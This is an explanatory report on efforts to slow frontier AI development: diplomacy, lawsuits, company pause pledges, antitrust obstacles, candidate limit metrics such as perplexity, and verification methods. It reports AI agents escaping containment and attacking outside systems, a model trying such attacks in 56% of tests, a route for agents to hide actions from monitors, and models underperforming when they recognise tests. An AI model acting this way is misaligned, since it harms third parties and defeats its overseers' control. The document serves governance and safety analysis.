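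World leaders discussed how to govern AI at the United Nations in September, and *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), a response from the Future of Life Institute, lists what happened that week. Twenty-two countries, led by Finland and Norway, declared that AI must stay under human control. Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing". Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, one of the companies OpenAI's agents had hacked, asked the Security Council for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. None of these appeals set a limit or a date, and President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

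Aguirre welcomed the appeals but considered them too vague. Aguirre wants every country to require companies to get a license before developing or releasing AI systems, make executives criminally liable for serious harm, shut unsafe companies out of its market and halt the most dangerous work, above all recursive self-improvement. Each country could adopt these rules without waiting for a treaty. If enough countries with large markets did so, foreign companies would also have a reason to comply. However, a developer that kept its best models for internal use might not care about losing customers abroad.

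Britain has the most specific diplomatic plan so far. It holds the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, in 2027, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to use it to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published on 30 November, sets out four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
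- Developers are open with governments and the public about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves good purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of criminals and other bad actors.

None of the four restricts how capable an AI system may become, despite the talk of a line in the sand. The first could still amount to a limit if governments took it literally. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). A government that insisted on being able to step in would have to stop developers from building those systems until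 someone found better methods. The compact would need to spell this out, because a company could otherwise claim its existing safeguards were good enough.

Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account of reporting by Politico, lists American reservations, China's ambitions and a very tight timetable among the obstacles. Britain has responded by presenting itself as what Stanciuc's *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (2026) calls an honest broker, and by offering other countries the institute's expertise. The institute is also due to publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Some members of parliament want stronger oversight now, but Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants an international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law.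 If the talks fail, Britain could have neither an international agreement nor a dedicated law.

Some campaigners have gone to court rather than wait for governments to agree. On 12 November Public Citizen, an American consumer group, and other nonprofits filed suit in San Francisco against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. Claims Journal reported that they want the court to block further development of the most advanced models under California's laws against unfair business practices, and that they cite the company leaders' own warnings as evidence. With an order against all five companies, none would have to trust the others to stop. But the order would not bind developers in China, so the companies can raise in court the objection that critics have made to every halt that leaves China out.

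## Can AI companies slow down together, and does the law let them?

AI companies could slow down without waiting for a court or a treaty. Each could do so alone, or several could agree to do it together, though such an agreement may be illegal in the United States. Most of their promises since 2023 fall somewhere between acting alone and acting jointly. Each company sets its own rules and keeps the right to relax them if a rival behaves recklessly.

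### Promises that depend on rivals

AI governance researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett set out an early plan for pausing together in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon. If a model failed, its developer would pause some of its work and notify the others, which would pause related work too. They would study the capability, add safeguards, and resume only after reaching safety thresholds.

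If only the company that finds a danger has to stop, every company has a reason not to look very hard. This plan addresses that by making them all stop, so a company that tests honestly loses time but not its place in the race. However, a company that is behind could also halt the leader by announcing a danger in its own model, so someone independent would have to confirm the result.

Alaga and Schuett described four versions of a joint pause. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign an agreement to pause, or let a single auditor test everyone's models and all pause whenever any model failed. A law could also require them to test and pause. Alaga and Schuett thought the plan promising, but warned that companies would have to find a way to carry it out without breaking antitrust law, which protects competition.

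At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. This was weaker than a joint limit, because each company chose its own thresholds and none had to stop if a rival's model failed a test.

Anthropic promised in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy to pause training if its models' capabilities outgrew its safety measures. In the October 2024 revision, it reserved the right to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent protection. It reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. It also said that if it lowered its safeguards, it would publicly admit the danger and press the US government to act.

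In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause regardless of what other companies did. *TIME* reported that under the new policy the company would match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts. It would delay development if its leaders believed both that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

OpenAI has a similar clause in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, the policy on when a model is too dangerous to build or release. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its requirements. It must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the decision publicly and judge that it will not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It also promises to stay more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind warned in its February 2025 framework that its precautions might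 depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

Such clauses make some sense, because once one company has released a model that helps criminals, strict safeguards on everyone else's models prevent less harm. But the clauses also let the least careful company lower the standard for the rest, even without intending to. Under them, bad news about a rival's model may make a company less cautious, whereas in Alaga and Schuett's plan it would make the company more cautious.

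Anthropic's newer condition has a different weakness. Suppose two companies are close together, and each has promised to delay if it is in the lead. If each thinks the other is ahead, neither has to delay, however dangerous their models are. Companies keep their best models secret for months, so they could easily make this mistake in good faith.

### OpenAI stops twice

One of these promises took effect in the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI found that AI agents it was testing had escaped and attacked other organisations' systems. The company then halted training twice but announced the first halt late, which is the main reason press reports differ on whether it halted in August or September.

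According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped its frontier models from running research tasks in which they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning (post-training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results) on its latest models intended for release. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, dates this pause to late July. OpenAI disclosed it only on 18 August, and Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model*, described it two days later as an indefinite halt. By then the two weeks were over, but OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold. That run restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

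OpenAI had meanwhile found a second reason for caution. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that an unreleased model, Astra, had reached the Critical level of its framework. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development at this point, and that the company had never before paused development over safety. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) adds that OpenAI told the White House voluntarily.

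OpenAI thus kept a promise to hold back during a fierce race. It used the time to build stronger barriers around its models and monitor them more closely. The monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. OpenAI also tested whether its models would attack surrounding systems when a task was too hard. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level but that its safeguards were good enough for release.

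Less than three weeks later, on 20 September, another agent being tested got past the new barriers and sent messages to a public chatbot. On 25 September, OpenAI announced that it had again stopped training its most capable models. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company resumed training on 1 October, so the second halt lasted at most eleven days.

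OpenAI decided for itself when its models were dangerous, when to stop and when its safeguards were good enough to start again. The September escape shows that such judgements can be wrong. Outside reviewers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, later disclosed that earlier in the year they had found several more weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its main safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

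Under coordinated pausing, other developers would also have paused related work in July. They had good reason to, since Anthropic and Meta soon found that their own models had been involved in similar breaches. OpenAI's promise covered only OpenAI. The company expects to "hit pause" again as AI develops, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026).

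### From Amodei's plan to the White House

Between the two halts, OpenAI was asking for outside help. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) described its appeals on 9 September, three days before Amodei published the first of two essays on pacing.

Amodei gave two reasons for changing course. AI had begun to speed up its own development that summer, and the July incident might be a warning of something much worse. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar group of agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

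Anthropic could take only the first of the plan's three steps, embedding outside evaluators, on its own. The second step is an agreement among companies in democratic countries. Amodei warned that some useful forms of coordination for this step were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

Altman, Musk and Hassabis all backed the plan, but this committed them to little. According to Kanchwala's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, Altman endorsed safety evaluations, independent auditors and shared standards, and stressed that pacing did not mean an end to innovation. A company can adopt those three measures without delaying any of its models.

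The government's answer came on 29 September, when President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord calls for four layers of control at each company that trains frontier models:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and keeps them from breaking into other systems.
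2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all of this.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. If they keep to the accord, outsiders will know more about what goes on inside them, which would help with any later agreement to slow down.

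But the accord does not ask anyone to slow down. It sets no limit on capabilities or the speed of development, includes no test result that would oblige a company to pause, and has no penalty for ignoring it. Trump called it morally binding and said that the companies should police themselves, though the accord left open the possibility of later laws. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks was pleased that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. The same day, OpenAI announced new products that would let AI act more independently.

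### What Anthropic did alone

In a second essay on 30 November, Amodei proposed five principles for a law on frontier AI. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, allow outside testing and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a final principle would regulate the pace of frontier AI development as a whole. He wants the government to have the power to block risky training.

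Anthropic also acted without waiting for a law. It postponed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay was a precaution, not a response to a particular security failure, according to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. The company also now requires a 14-day wait before a frontier model can be used to help build later ones. Amodei admitted that this was much shorter than the 60 days the essay recommends for everyone.

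The 46-day difference is a rough measure of how much longer Anthropic is prepared to wait only if its rivals do the same. The company could legally have waited 60 days on its own. Amodei presumably thought it would lose too much of its lead by doing so, as the theory of a race predicts, but a critic could equally conclude that the company doesn't consider the longer wait urgent.

Hours later, Altman and Brockman called for shared limits on superintelligence, which Pachocki had proposed measuring by perplexity. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future, and that every frontier lab should be willing to promise the same. Constantin reports that they wanted common rules because cautious labs would otherwise fall behind. By the end of November, the heads of two leading rivals were publicly asking for much the same thing, which in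 most industries would be a reason to seek legal advice.

### Why an agreement could be illegal

The main American law against collusion, the Sherman Act of 1890, bans agreements in restraint of trade. Courts treat some agreements between rivals as illegal without asking whether they did any good, including agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or produce less. For most others, judges use the *rule of reason*, weighing the harm to competition against any benefits to it. Courts can fine a company up to $100 million and imprison its managers for up to ten years, and customers can claim three times their losses.

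Suppose two AI companies agree to delay their next models by six weeks. A prosecutor could argue that this is an agreement to produce less and therefore automatically illegal. The companies would call it a safety standard and ask the court to apply the rule of reason. The outcome is hard to predict because the usual cases concern companies that want to raise prices, while these two may be trying to prevent a disaster.

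An agreement between AI companies to slow down might be illegal even if its purpose is safety. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a professional society that had forbidden its engineers to compete on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and engineers who disagreed could ask Congress to change the law.

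An agreement about research can also be illegal. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the largest American carmakers of agreeing to slow the development and installation of pollution controls, and they settled without admitting it. A delay in AI might keep a dangerous product off the market rather than a safety device, but a court that declines to weigh safety may treat that difference as irrelevant.

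The law still lets a company slow down alone, as Anthropic and OpenAI did. Companies may also campaign together for legislation, even if it would hurt their competitors, because the Supreme Court has held since 1961 that antitrust law does not forbid petitioning the government. Courts usually accept common technical standards if companies do not use them to shut out rivals. Companies therefore take much less legal risk by agreeing on how to test models than by agreeing on when to train them.

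A company may also copy a rival's caution, as long as the two have not agreed on it. Amodei relies on this in what Anthropic calls a race to the top. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, Amodei writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This could work well for an inexpensive safety test, but it is less likely to work for a long delay, because a rival could use the delay to catch up.

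Alaga and Schuett's four versions of coordinated pausing carry different legal risks. A voluntary pause involves no agreement to prosecute if each developer really does decide for itself, and when a law requires the pause, the companies are only obeying it. The other two versions, a pausing agreement and a shared auditor, are riskier, but they would give companies the most confidence in one another without a new law.

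### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's first essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They argue that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement among competitors when they publicly supported slowing AI development, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

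The subscribers have to show that the companies made an agreement. In 2007 the Supreme Court ruled that pointing to similar behavior by rivals is not enough, because companies in the same situation often make the same choice independently. The July incident could have led the leaders of all four companies to the same position independently, and much of what they supported was government action, which they may lawfully request together. The subscribers also have to show that they lost something, such as a better model that the companies would otherwise have released.

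Companies can collude in public. In 2006 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Valassis, a printer of newspaper coupons, of using a call with investors to invite its only major rival to end a price war. On the call, Valassis had announced what it would do if the rival cooperated. An AI chief executive who says "we will wait 60 days if the others do" is making the same kind of conditional offer, the kind the theory of joint restraint recommends. The FTC could object to such an invitation even if no one accepted it.

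So the lawsuit may discourage companies from coordinating even if it fails. A cautious lawyer would advise an executive to say less about delays and not to discuss them with competitors.

### Ways to make it legal

The government could run the agreement itself. Under the Defense Production Act, a law on supplying the country in emergencies, officials can bring competitors together to make a voluntary agreement, and companies that follow it have a defence against antitrust claims. The attorney general must first find that an agreement that restricted competition less would not serve the purpose. The government used this power in 2020 to let medical suppliers plan together during the pandemic. To use it for AI, officials would have to argue that slower development helps national defence. In September, Trump told reporters that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes".

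The White House Accord does not provide the same protection. In 1940 the Supreme Court ruled that officials' knowledge and possible approval did not make it legal for oil companies to coordinate their purchases to support prices, because only Congress could give them immunity. If the signatories used their regular meetings to agree on a delay, Trump's signature on the accord would probably not protect them.

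Regulators could also issue guidance. A company can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would object. In 2020 the department told six drug companies that it would not challenge their plan to share information about manufacturing capacity for COVID-19 antibody treatments. In 2014 it and the FTC jointly reassured companies that they could exchange information about cyberattacks. Guidance is quick and needs no new law, but the department can speak only for itself, so subscribers could still sue.

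Amodei has asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman has said that safety work need not wait for one. Both could be right, since they may mean different kinds of work. Companies can share methods for containing agents without much legal risk, but few lawyers would let them agree on a date for the next training run. A waiver that also stopped customers from suing would need a new or existing act of Congress.

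In November the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, put the question to antitrust experts in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most of those who answered opposed a formal exemption from antitrust law but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance suits the common standards and incident reports that companies already want to share, but it would do much less for a joint delay, which companies would need to stop a race. An exemption is also risky, because executives allowed to discuss how fast to train models could easily go on to discuss prices.

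Legislation would avoid the problem. If Congress required every frontier developer to wait 60 days, A and B would not need to agree or even speak to each other. The rule would also bind companies that would refuse to join a voluntary agreement. This is a strong reason to prefer Amodei's November proposal for a law to a private agreement, but the proposal depends on a Congress and a president willing to act. It also gives the companies a large part in writing the rules they will have to follow.

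### Caution or self-interest?

Sacks and Karpf both accuse Amodei of trying to get rules that favour Anthropic, but they want opposite remedies. Sacks fears that regulation would burden start-ups and protect the large companies. Karpf wants stronger regulation and objects to letting the industry design it. Karpf believes Amodei's concern is sincere but argues that all the September proposals would benefit Anthropic, partly because the government would require its competitors to adopt tests and audits that Anthropic already uses. Karpf points out that supervisors can discipline a bank because the law puts them there, whereas an AI company can choose and pay its own evaluators. Karpf also cites Lina Khan, a former head of the FTC, who says the agency could do much more under existing law to hold AI companies responsible for harm.

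The companies' earlier proposals for federal rules, both published in June, give this charge some support, though more against OpenAI than against Anthropic. Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that OpenAI described pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law, far more fully than it described how to measure danger, where to set thresholds or who would assess the models. If Congress settled pre-emption first, companies could escape stricter state laws before the federal system worked. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic opposed overriding state laws unless the federal law was at least as strong as its own proposal, and wanted states to stay free to regulate matters such as child safety. Anthropic would have had little reason to ask for this if it were interested only in weak rules.

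The companies reply that the market punishes a company for being careful alone. OpenAI says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost", but it has not published a figure. Investors do not seem to have been very alarmed. Five days after OpenAI announced the pause, Basu reported that the company was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. But an eleven-day pause is a poor guide to a six-month one, during which a company could lose its whole lead. Karpf notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing, whereas Altman said that OpenAI would delay its own until it could "make confident safety decisions".

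Anthropic can be sincere about the danger and still profit from the rules it proposes, so it is more useful to ask which companies each rule would burden most. Risk assessments and audits cost a small company a larger share of its budget than a big one, so Sacks has a point about those. A 60-day wait before a new frontier model can help build the next would slow the leader most and hardly affect a start-up far behind the frontier. If Anthropic is in the lead, this part of its plan would work against its position. Congress could exempt small developers from the audits until they approach the frontier, which would answer much of Sacks's objection. To answer Karpf's objection, Congress would also have to let public officials choose the evaluators and set the thresholds.

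## What should a shared limit measure?

Whoever sets the thresholds must first decide what to measure. A good measure would track the danger closely, be hard to manipulate and still work a year later. None of the six main candidates meets all three criteria.

| Measure | What it tracks | How a developer could get round it | How it ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Resources put into a model | Use better algorithms, or shift work to post-training | Fast, because algorithms improve |
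| Capability tests | Performance on chosen tasks | Make the model do worse on the tests | Fast, because models reach the top scores |
| Perplexity | How well a model predicts text | Spoil the score, or rely on post-training | Slowly as a scale, but models with the same score become more capable |
| Waiting periods | Time between models | Make each model a bigger jump, or call it an update | Slowly |
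| Estimated risk | Someone's judgement of the chance of a disaster | Choose favourable assumptions | Each new model needs a new estimate |
| Research bans | The kind of work people do | Relabel the work | Whenever someone finds a route that is not on the list |

### Why a compute cap leaks

A developer can work out in advance how much compute a training run will use. An H100 chip has a peak speed of about 10^15 operations a second and reaches perhaps 40% of that in practice, so a run of 10^26 operations would occupy about 29,000 of them for 100 days. An inspector could check the developer's figure against the number of chips in the building and the electricity they use.

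A fixed cap on compute gets weaker over time even if everyone complies, because better algorithms produce more capability from the same amount of compute. If algorithms keep becoming three times as efficient each year, the rate that Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025, a training run of 10^26 operations in two years' time will achieve what takes 9 × 10^26 today. To hold capability steady, the parties would have to cut the cap by two-thirds every year. If AI helped researchers make two years' worth of these improvements in one, the parties would have to cut the cap to a ninth of its level in that year.

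Anthropic's models show that a fixed compute limit can miss frontier models. Its chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 were each trained with less than 10^26 operations, and often far less. These included models that advanced the frontier, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). If President Biden's 2023 order had still been in force, it would not have required Anthropic to report most of those training runs.

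Developers can also put more compute into post-training, or let a finished model work longer on each problem. A cap on all the compute a company uses for AI research would cover more of this than a cap on single training runs. It would also slow the search for better algorithms, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on David Manheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026), prefers compute caps to every other form of pacing and considers it crucial to limit AI research as a whole.

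### Pachocki's common limits

On 22 November 2026 Pachocki proposed measuring a model's perplexity after pre-training instead of inputs such as compute. If a better algorithm produces a stronger model from the same chips, perplexity falls and the gain counts toward the limit. A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz considers this much better than measuring compute alone, because so much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

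In pre-training, a model learns to predict text one *token* at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability. Take a text of N tokens that the model has not seen before, and let p₁, p₂, … p_N be the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next. Then:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

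Log-perplexity, measured here in nats, is the same as pre-training loss, which developers try to reduce. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, the same uncertainty as a coin toss.

OpenAI had never published these scores. It measured them on its own internal source code, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). The table shows the abilities that Pachocki associates with each score, as listed in 杨's *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* (2026).

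| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Model | New abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 2.69 | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | 2.48 | GPT-4 | Effective step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Below 2.23 | Later models | Major advances in cybersecurity and higher mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 2.14 | A later model | Solutions to long-standing open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | Future models | Unknown |

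Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities in the 0.68–0.70 window but does not know what they will be, and thinks nobody may be testing for them yet. Pachocki wants the labs to agree on how to evaluate such models, and how to look for flaws in the arguments that they are safe, before anyone first uses them.

The labs would also commit to common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements". No lab would cross a limit until people could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of misbehaviour in the reasoning a model writes out. The labs would then set another limit with its own milestone. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, notes that Pachocki does not say where the first limit should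 be or when it should start.

If the labs chose 0.70, they could train models down to that score but no lower until, for example, independent testers showed that a new monitor reliably caught misbehaviour in models that did not write out their reasoning.

There is evidence that lower perplexity makes models harder to monitor. Pachocki was a senior author of *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), which found that models with lower perplexity reason better without writing anything down. This gives a monitor that reads their written reasoning less information. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collected further evidence of a strong correlation. A perplexity limit would therefore restrain one of the things that make monitoring harder while researchers look for a better way to do it.

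### When 0.70 is no better than 0.80

Manheim objects that scores per token are not comparable between companies. Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their perplexity without making them better at prediction.

For example, suppose two models each have a total loss of 800 nats on the same passage. One splits it into 1,000 tokens and scores 800/1,000 = 0.80 nats per token. The other splits it into 1,150 tokens and scores 800/1,150, or about 0.70. They predict the passage equally well, but under a limit of 0.70 the second model's developer has to stop, while the first model's developer can continue until the model's total loss falls to 700 nats. A company could also exploit this by switching to longer tokens. If its model had the same total loss over 800 tokens, it would score 1.00.

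The remedy is to divide the total loss by something that does not depend on how a model splits text, such as the number of bytes used to store it. If the passage is 4,000 bytes long, both models score 0.20 nats per byte. Supporters of Pachocki's proposal told Manheim that this adjustment would not be hard. They are probably right, because Ivanov has already made it for 19 models with published weights. Everyone must also use the same text, since some texts are easier to predict than others. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think that a third party could easily build a shared set of test texts.

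OpenAI's published scores are almost certainly per token. If they were per byte, GPT-3.5's 0.99 nats would be about 1.4 bits per byte, which is worse than the 0.93 or so that OpenAI's far weaker GPT-2 scored on Wikipedia text in 2019. Mowshowitz also reports a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected its scores for GPT-4o splitting text differently from GPT-4. Per-byte scores would not need that correction. Other companies therefore can't adopt 0.70 as a limit without first measuring their models and OpenAI's on the same text, in the same unit.

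*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that each lab currently uses its own data and units, so only the shapes of their curves can be compared. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that even the shape of OpenAI's curve may partly be an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI admits that it had little unseen text to test on. Another criticism is that newer models train more on code, so a test on code makes them look better than they are. Ivanov found that the choice between code, web pages and other text made little difference for the open models, which is mildly reassuring.

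### Gains that perplexity misses

Pachocki acknowledges that reasoning at the time of use does not lower perplexity, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model that thinks for an hour may solve a problem that it could not solve in a second, but its pre-training perplexity is the same in both cases.

Log-perplexity can miss large gains in capability. GPT-4o has a log-perplexity of about 0.904 and scores 127 on a capability index used by Anthropic. The reasoning model o3 has a log-perplexity of about 0.902 but scores 149, as oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) shows. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than either, at 0.876, but scores 137, lower than o3. A limit that barred models with a log-perplexity below 0.90 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

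The open models that Ivanov studied still improved about half as fast at a fixed perplexity, but their developers were also free to improve pre-training. Under a limit, developers would put more effort into post-training, so the remaining growth might be faster than that.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, worries that a limit on loss would encourage labs to rely more on reinforcement learning, which he thinks could be more dangerous. He still values loss as a research tool, partly because developers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training. According to Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026), Anthropic also warns that labs could use the time under a limit to find better training methods. Larsen and colleagues think existing pre-trained models may already be good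 enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build smarter systems despite the limit.

Companies normally want perplexity to be low, but under a limit they could also try to make it look high. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It gives any text containing a Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity on such text is infinite, although it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick, but perhaps not a subtler one, such as training on data that makes the model worse at predicting the test text. Larsen and colleagues want auditors to read the training code and data, and to give the model extra training that might bring out hidden abilities. But if a company switches from next-token prediction to another training method, auditors may not be able to tell whether it is cheating or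 doing legitimate research.

Another of Pachocki's caveats is that nobody knows the lowest possible score, because some text is unpredictable and nobody knows how much. Going from 0.76 to 0.68 removes half of the avoidable error if the lowest possible score is 0.60, but only 22% if it is 0.40. The labs would therefore be choosing a limit without knowing how large an improvement it allows.

Larsen and colleagues still think a perplexity limit would do more good than harm if a reasonable third party administered it. They would like it much more if it also restricted the build-up of better algorithms that companies discover but don't use.

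### Tests, waits, risk ceilings and research bans

Capability tests seem the most direct measure, because people worry about what AI can do. A limit could forbid any model that breaks into a certain share of well-protected test networks. But a developer would learn that a model had crossed this limit only after building it. Loss, which measures how well a model predicts source code, is easier to forecast, and Lorica points out that it has remained useful while many tests have become obsolete. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, and Pachocki expects them to get better at recognising tests. A low score could then mean that a model is weak, that it is deliberately underperforming, or that its developer has trained it to fail.

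A waiting period avoids the problem of measuring intelligence. An inspector only has to check dates and decide what counts as a new model, though companies would argue about what counts. Unlike a compute cap, a fixed wait holds developers back more as they speed up. If a company takes four months to develop each model and must then stop work for two, it produces two models a year instead of three. If AI cuts development to two months, the same wait leaves the company with three models a year instead of six. The effect is smaller under Amodei's plan for a wait of 60 to 90 days, because developers keep working on the next model during the wait, with help from older models. A company could also respond by making larger improvements with each model.

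A ceiling on estimated risk would limit the danger itself. The parties might agree that no model may have more than a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the ceiling would not need to change when someone invented a new training method. But nobody can measure that chance. One honest evaluator might put it at 0.5% and another at 5%, so whether a company could continue would depend on who evaluated its model. Larsen and colleagues consider perplexity harder to manipulate than a promise to write a convincing safety case, because it is at least a concrete number. A risk ceiling might work better as a reason to stop than as proof that continuing is safe.

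The remaining option is to ban certain research, such as work on better pre-training algorithms or experiments that AI systems run without supervision. Such a ban could stop the improvements that make a compute cap less effective. But the same experiment can make a model both safer and more capable, and a researcher can develop an idea without leaving much evidence for an inspector to find. Whoever drafts the ban also has to anticipate new methods. If the labs had banned only pre-training research in 2023, they could still have developed reasoning models.

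Kaplan therefore wants to combine several measures: general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Pachocki also wants measurements besides perplexity. The limit would still need a rule for combining them. If a company must stop when it exceeds the threshold on any one measure, a single false alarm can halt it. A company that must stop only after exceeding every threshold can keep going by manipulating one measure. The first rule is safer, but the companies would accept it only if they trusted every measure.

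## How would a breach be detected and punished?

Rivals that have agreed what to measure still have to detect a breach. Suppose countries A and B have promised to train no model with more than 10^25 operations. B then fills an undeclared building with 10,000 H100 chips and starts a larger run. At normal efficiency, the run passes the limit after about 29 days. To find the chips before then, A has those 29 days plus the time B spends gathering the chips and preparing the building.

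*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six layers of checks for projects that use thousands of chips. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, taps on the network that connects them, and sensors that record things such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. Each layer is meant to do four things: confirm that a declared training run happened as declared, check that the run followed the rules, make sure that declared data centres did nothing else, and establish that there are no undeclared ones. A party that wants to cheat will do so where the other is least likely to notice, so strict checks on declared work achieve little if nobody looks for undeclared data centres.

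The times in the table below come from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) and cover both designing a method and putting it in place. They are counted from when governments begin serious work, and they assume that governments want the checks as urgently as the United States wanted security after 11 September 2001. Scher and Thiergart have low confidence in most of these estimates. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, July 2026) still described the technical solutions as unfinished.

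| Method | What exists now | What is missing | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Sales records and a small number of chip factories | The owners of many older chips | Under 1 year |
| Satellite images and financial intelligence | Both, in national agencies | A way to recognise small sites | Under 1 year |
| Inspectors who count chips | Precedents from nuclear arms control | Permission to enter | Under 1 year |
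| Whistleblowers, interviews and spies | Long-established programmes | Safe contact with staff in rival countries | Under 1 year |
| Sensors in data centres | Basic power meters | Enough devices, and reliable ways to interpret the readings | 1–3 years |
| Protected computing inside chips | Early versions, including on the H100 | Protection against a determined state | 1–4 years |
| Location checks by signal timing | Secret keys in some chips | Keys that a state cannot extract | 2–4 years |
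| Tamper-proof devices beside chips | Designs | A processor and a casing that both sides trust | 2–5 years |
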